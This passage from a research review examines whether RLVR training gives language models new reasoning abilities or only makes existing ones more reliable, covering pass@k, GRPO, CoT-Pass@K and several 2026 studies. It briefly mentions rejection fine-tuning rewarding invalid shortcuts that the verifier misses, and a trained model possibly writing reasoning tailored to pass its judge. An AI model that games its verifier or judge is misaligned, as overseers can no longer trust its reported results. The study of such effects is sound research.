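- A parallel contraction combines independent moves. If *q* can become *nd* and *s* can become *iq*, it turns *ndiq* into *qs* in one step.

The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. The researchers checked the model's steps and found that it first improved at single contractions, then began to combine them, and finally used a stable set of valid shortcuts.

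A defender of the elicitation view could reply that the token limit made the problems hard. Every problem can be solved with single contractions, so a model with a higher limit would not need shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that RLVR can produce shorter procedures, but it does not show that RLVR lets a model solve problems it could never solve with steps it already knew. Still, the pretraining data contained no shortcuts, and the pretrained model could not solve the hardest problems under the test conditions.

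### Why failed attempts matter

Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model at first, but the gains levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, which resembled useful ones but broke the rules of the grammar. These shortcuts could still earn a reward because the verifier did not check whether each step was valid.

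GRPO has an advantage here because it also learns from failures. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group succeed, and that a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Apart from clipping and the drift penalty, the total advantage of the rollouts that contain the step is

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

The total is positive if the step is more common among successes than among failures, and negative if it is less common. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The total is then $2\times(0.5-1)=-1$, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy both successes, including the shortcut.

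In theory, the two methods would change the model in the same direction if they had unlimited samples and made very small updates, according to Abdulsalam and colleagues. They differ in practice because rejection fine-tuning repeatedly copies a limited number of successful attempts, including any mistakes in them. This could also help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly on the string functions, although Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

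### The same test on a pretrained language model

The grammar model was small, and its shortcuts were fixed strings of letters that it might have memorized. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits step by step. They replaced the names of operations such as AND with arbitrary symbols so that the model could not rely on what it had already learned about those names. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it what the symbols meant and how to remove one operation at a time.

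With a limit of 128 tokens, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that did not need shortcuts. It rarely solved circuits that did need them, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts at each circuit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Every solution used at least one valid shortcut, and none contained an invalid step.

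The next table lists the shortcuts the researchers examined. The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so $Y \oplus Y$ is always false. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during RLVR | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
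| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorized particular strings. It also applied the third shortcut, which it had not needed in training. Like the first two, that shortcut removes a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model never used the fourth shortcut, which has a different structure.

Qwen3-4B had probably encountered all four rules during pretraining, since they are standard in logic. If RLVR had only recovered textbook knowledge, the fourth rule might have appeared too. Its absence fits better with the model having built shortcuts from the steps it had practiced, but one missing rule is limited evidence.

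### Features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looks for new abilities inside a model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to words associated with reasoning than to other text. Thirteen features scored near zero early in training and clearly above zero by the end. One responded to openings such as "Identify the condition", and another to the phrase "we can write" before an equation.

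The evidence does not establish the researchers' conclusion that RLVR created new reasoning behaviors. They built the tool from the internal activity of the final model, so it could miss features that mattered more at the start of training. A feature that scored near zero could also have been active but responded equally to reasoning words and other text. One of the features they highlight responds to the standard phrase that introduces a final answer, so it may reflect a change in format rather than in reasoning.

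### What the starting model had to provide

In the three main experiments, the model had the necessary skills before RLVR but could not reliably combine them into a working procedure. In a further test, Yuan and colleagues gave a model the same RLVR practice in combining string functions but did not first teach it basic Countdown problems. The model failed completely on harder Countdown problems, which shows how much depended on having the basic skills first.

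Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining data in their grammar experiment. When contractions rarely followed one another, RLVR never reliably produced shortcuts. Increasing the total number of contractions to match a dataset that had led to shortcuts, while keeping most of them isolated, made little difference. The model needed to know the individual rules and to have seen contractions in sequence before RLVR could compress them into shortcuts.

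## The points on which the two views part

Both sides agree that RLVR raises single-attempt accuracy and that it builds on skills the starting model already has. They disagree about what a fall in pass@k at large $k$ means, how much the result depends on the starting model, and whether experiments on small open models apply to the most capable models.

### Whether a lower pass@k rules out new abilities

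On mathematics problems, pass@k counts a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes starting models look better than they are. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, which uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

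Checking every solution by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times. They also read solutions themselves when a problem had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-Pass@K of zero.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $k$ up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was held after the starting model's training data ended, so leaked answers cannot explain the result there.

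The judge's mistakes could affect the two models differently. Suppose that the starting model finds one sound solution in 1,024 attempts and the trained model finds 300. If the judge wrongly rejects the starting model's only sound solution, the problem counts as unsolved for that model, whereas the trained model would still get credit after many such mistakes. Wen and colleagues call the use of a model as judge a key limitation, and they acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. By contrast, in a small hand check, Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning for most of the problems that a starting model rarely solved.

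The advantage did not appear on every test. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition test, the starting model could already solve most problems with enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no gain. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training set had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. If so, the advantage on AIME may not extend far beyond the kind of problem used in training.

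Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can favor sound reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. With many rollouts per problem, the average GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{flawed}}=-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

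where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more common. But $p$ must be above zero to begin with, so the argument explains greater reliability and fits the elicitation view equally well. The effect also stops once every answer is correct. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, the model reached that point on many training problems after about 400 steps, yet typically only about 70% of its correct answers to them had sound reasoning.

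Correct answers are harder to guess in coding tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. However, DeepSeek had distilled that starting model from R1, so the result concerns RLVR after distillation. Yue and colleagues tested DeepCoder-14B, a coding model also trained from an R1-distilled model, and found the usual pattern, in which the starting model catches up given more attempts.

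*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger difference on a narrower task. A 27-billion-parameter model had to turn descriptions of what a program should do into checks that a computer can run. Within 256 attempts, the RLVR-trained model solved 33 problems that its fine-tuned starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. RLVR can therefore widen the measured range of problems a model can solve, though it often fails to on mathematics tests.

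Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but argue that the fall can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For $k=256$, the rate at which pass@$k$ rises with $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 256 when $p$ is zero, about 20 when $p$ is 1%, and almost zero when $p$ is 12.5%. Further training on a problem the model already solves one time in eight therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers its chance of solving other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

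In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%, so the model spent more and more of its training on problems it had nearly mastered.

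The researchers also followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of them, mostly early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Chance can produce some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and may then succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything.

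A further experiment avoids some of this uncertainty. When researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's level. Ordinary GRPO gets no learning signal from such problems, but here every wrong attempt received a reward of −1, which made similar attempts less likely. The model improved without training on any correct solutions. A supporter of the elicitation view could reply that training suppressed wrong approaches and so made correct ones the model already had more likely.

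Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. With this method, pass@256 matched or exceeded the starting model's on all four tests, but the gain was at most 0.4 points on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, the gain was 10 points, or three problems out of 30. These results are stronger evidence that training can avoid losing coverage than that it adds much. They also come from models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

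Formal proofs would allow a cleaner test because a program can check every step without a judge. Researchers could then sample both the base model and the RLVR-trained model until the lists of solved problems stopped changing.

### How much depends on the starting model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RLVR creates new abilities has no single answer, because the effect depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu proposes two measurements. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable $k$. The other is how reliably it carries out each necessary step when told which step to take. Together, they give three regimes:

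| Regime | Complete solutions before RLVR | Individual steps before RLVR | Expected effect of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Available | Reliable | Large gain at small $k$, little at large $k$ |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Gain at small and large $k$, if training finds enough successes |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing or unreliable | Little or no gain until other training supplies the missing skill |

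Recalling facts seems to fit the amplification regime. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made models much better at answering trivia questions within 64 attempts, but their lead over the starting models shrank as attempts approached 256. The researchers conclude that training mainly made stored facts easier to recall. Qu illustrates the composition-limited regime with the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

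To test the framework, Qu taught three small models operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applying F and then G to 41752 gives 17524 and then 47524. The test problems combined two to four operations and always included both F and G. The verifier checked every intermediate string, so a correct final answer received no reward if any earlier step was wrong.

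Before GRPO, each model received one of several kinds of supervised training. Some versions learned only F, while others learned both operations separately. Some then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. The table shows pass@64 before and after GRPO:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
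| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but never combined them successfully, and they did not improve. Gemma also scored zero on the test problems before GRPO, but reached 50% afterward. Qu later found that, before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Those rare successes were apparently enough for Gemma to learn from.

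Qu's results are stronger evidence that occasional complete solutions matter than that mastering individual steps matters. The versions that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples still failed almost every separate test of G, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved after GRPO. Qu acknowledges that the test of individual steps has not yet been shown to improve predictions.

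RLVR needs occasional successes to reward, which may also explain why Yuan and colleagues could teach a model to combine functions without worked examples of combinations, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve some two-function problems when given many attempts.

Even when successes occur, training can reinforce the wrong method. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study this mathematically with a quantity they call the task-advantage ratio:

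$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model takes this step})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it takes a different step})}.$$

Training makes a step more likely when $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. Suppose a correct first step leads to success only 2% of the time because the model usually makes mistakes later, while a crude shortcut succeeds 10% of the time. Then $\rho$ for the correct step is 0.2, so training pushes the model toward the shortcut. A stronger starting model, which makes fewer later mistakes, could learn the correct method from the same rewards. The analysis assumes a fixed set of skills and covers only how the model chooses among them, so it cannot show whether RLVR creates new individual skills.

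Earlier stages of training also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the models' existing output. Thirty-two attempts are too few to establish a model's full reasoning boundary, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning a model first can change what reinforcement learning appears to do.

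The type of task may matter too. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more by interacting with an environment over many turns, and some later experiments support this. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained with each of three algorithms stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, with 64 attempts, capability expanded clearly for one category of question, modestly for another, and not at all for a third.

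If RLVR stalls because the model never succeeds, developers can supply a few solutions first. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they:

1. sampled each training problem 256 times to find out how hard it was for the current model;
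2. chose 20 problems that the model rarely solved or had just failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them;
3. ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Averaged over the five models and three mathematics tests, curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem. They also failed in 38 cases where their starting models had succeeded, which the net figures do not show.

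The teacher's solutions may have introduced the new methods, so these gains do not show what reinforcement learning can do alone. The main comparison included no model that received the teacher's solutions without GRPO, so it cannot separate the two effects. Some baseline scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt before training. A short limit on response length could produce such a score, in which case some of the improvement may come from fitting answers within the limit.

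A stronger test of Qu's framework would require recording a prediction for each model and task before RLVR begins, and using ordinary mathematics or programming problems as well as invented ones.

### Whether the results apply to frontier models

No developer appears to have published a comparison of a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning at large $k$. Outside researchers usually cannot run this comparison on closed models because the companies offer access only to the finished model.

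The closest evidence comes from a few large models. Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning alone and no distillation, which makes the pair well suited to a pass@k comparison. *Magistral* (2025) reports a gain of nearly 50% in single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024. In a preliminary test by Yue and colleagues, Magistral Medium's advantage shrank with more attempts, as it did for smaller models.

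By contrast, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that both the average score and the best score among $K$ attempts rose during reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding agent from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It concludes that training widened the range of correct solutions the model could reach, but it does not state $K$ in its discussion. If $K$ was only 8 or 16, the rise would be compatible with either view. *KARL* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its search agent learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed, but the starting model had only 16 attempts at each.

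Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained another trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six tests. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of 66 difficult command-line tasks, it went from solving none to solving five. This may not be a new ability, because the researchers ran each test only once and the original model might have solved the same tasks with more attempts. On another test, half of the original model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the checks for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned to finish its work more carefully.

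If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it cannot have memorized the proof. But the proof alone does not show how much of the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, the computing power used in the search, or guidance from mathematicians.

A new proof is also compatible with the elicitation view, because a model can combine familiar steps in a new way. Suppose a proof requires 200 correct decisions in a row. A starting model that gets each one right 90% of the time would complete the proof about 7 times in 10 billion attempts. If training raised that rate to 99%, the model would succeed in about 13% of attempts. Each step would be only somewhat more reliable, but the model could now complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call this elicitation or a new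 ability.

A developer could provide better evidence by saving a copy of a frontier model before reinforcement learning and testing both versions on the same recent problems, with the same tools and many attempts.

### Predicting abilities before training

If RLVR only makes existing abilities reliable, developers can sample the starting model many times to estimate the most it could gain from training. Yue and colleagues treat the starting model's pass@256 as an approximate upper limit on the trained model's pass@1. Even if that limit holds, it does not predict how close to it training will get, and the models they trained stayed far below it.

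Success over many attempts (pass@k at large $k$) can still help developers choose which model to train. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using it to select among fine-tuned models, because the model with the best score before reinforcement learning is not always the best afterward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that starting models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after training. These relationships help rank models, but they do not show that a starting model's pass@k limits what the trained model can solve. In *AuXSpec*, the trained model solved 88.2% of problems within 8 attempts, while its starting model solved 85.7% within 256.

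If RLVR can build new procedures, developers also need to test whether the model has the parts those procedures require. Qu proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. A much higher success rate than the model achieves without those steps would suggest that it can carry out the later steps but has trouble reaching them. Researchers have not shown that such tests predict the result of RLVR on realistic tasks.

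The difference between the two views matters most when a developer wants to rule out an ability before training. On the elicitation view, repeated failure by the starting model is fairly strong evidence that training won't produce the ability. On the new-ability view, it is much weaker evidence, especially if the model has the individual skills and training will include easier versions of the task. Gemma failed every attempt at Qu's test problems before GRPO and solved half of them afterward.
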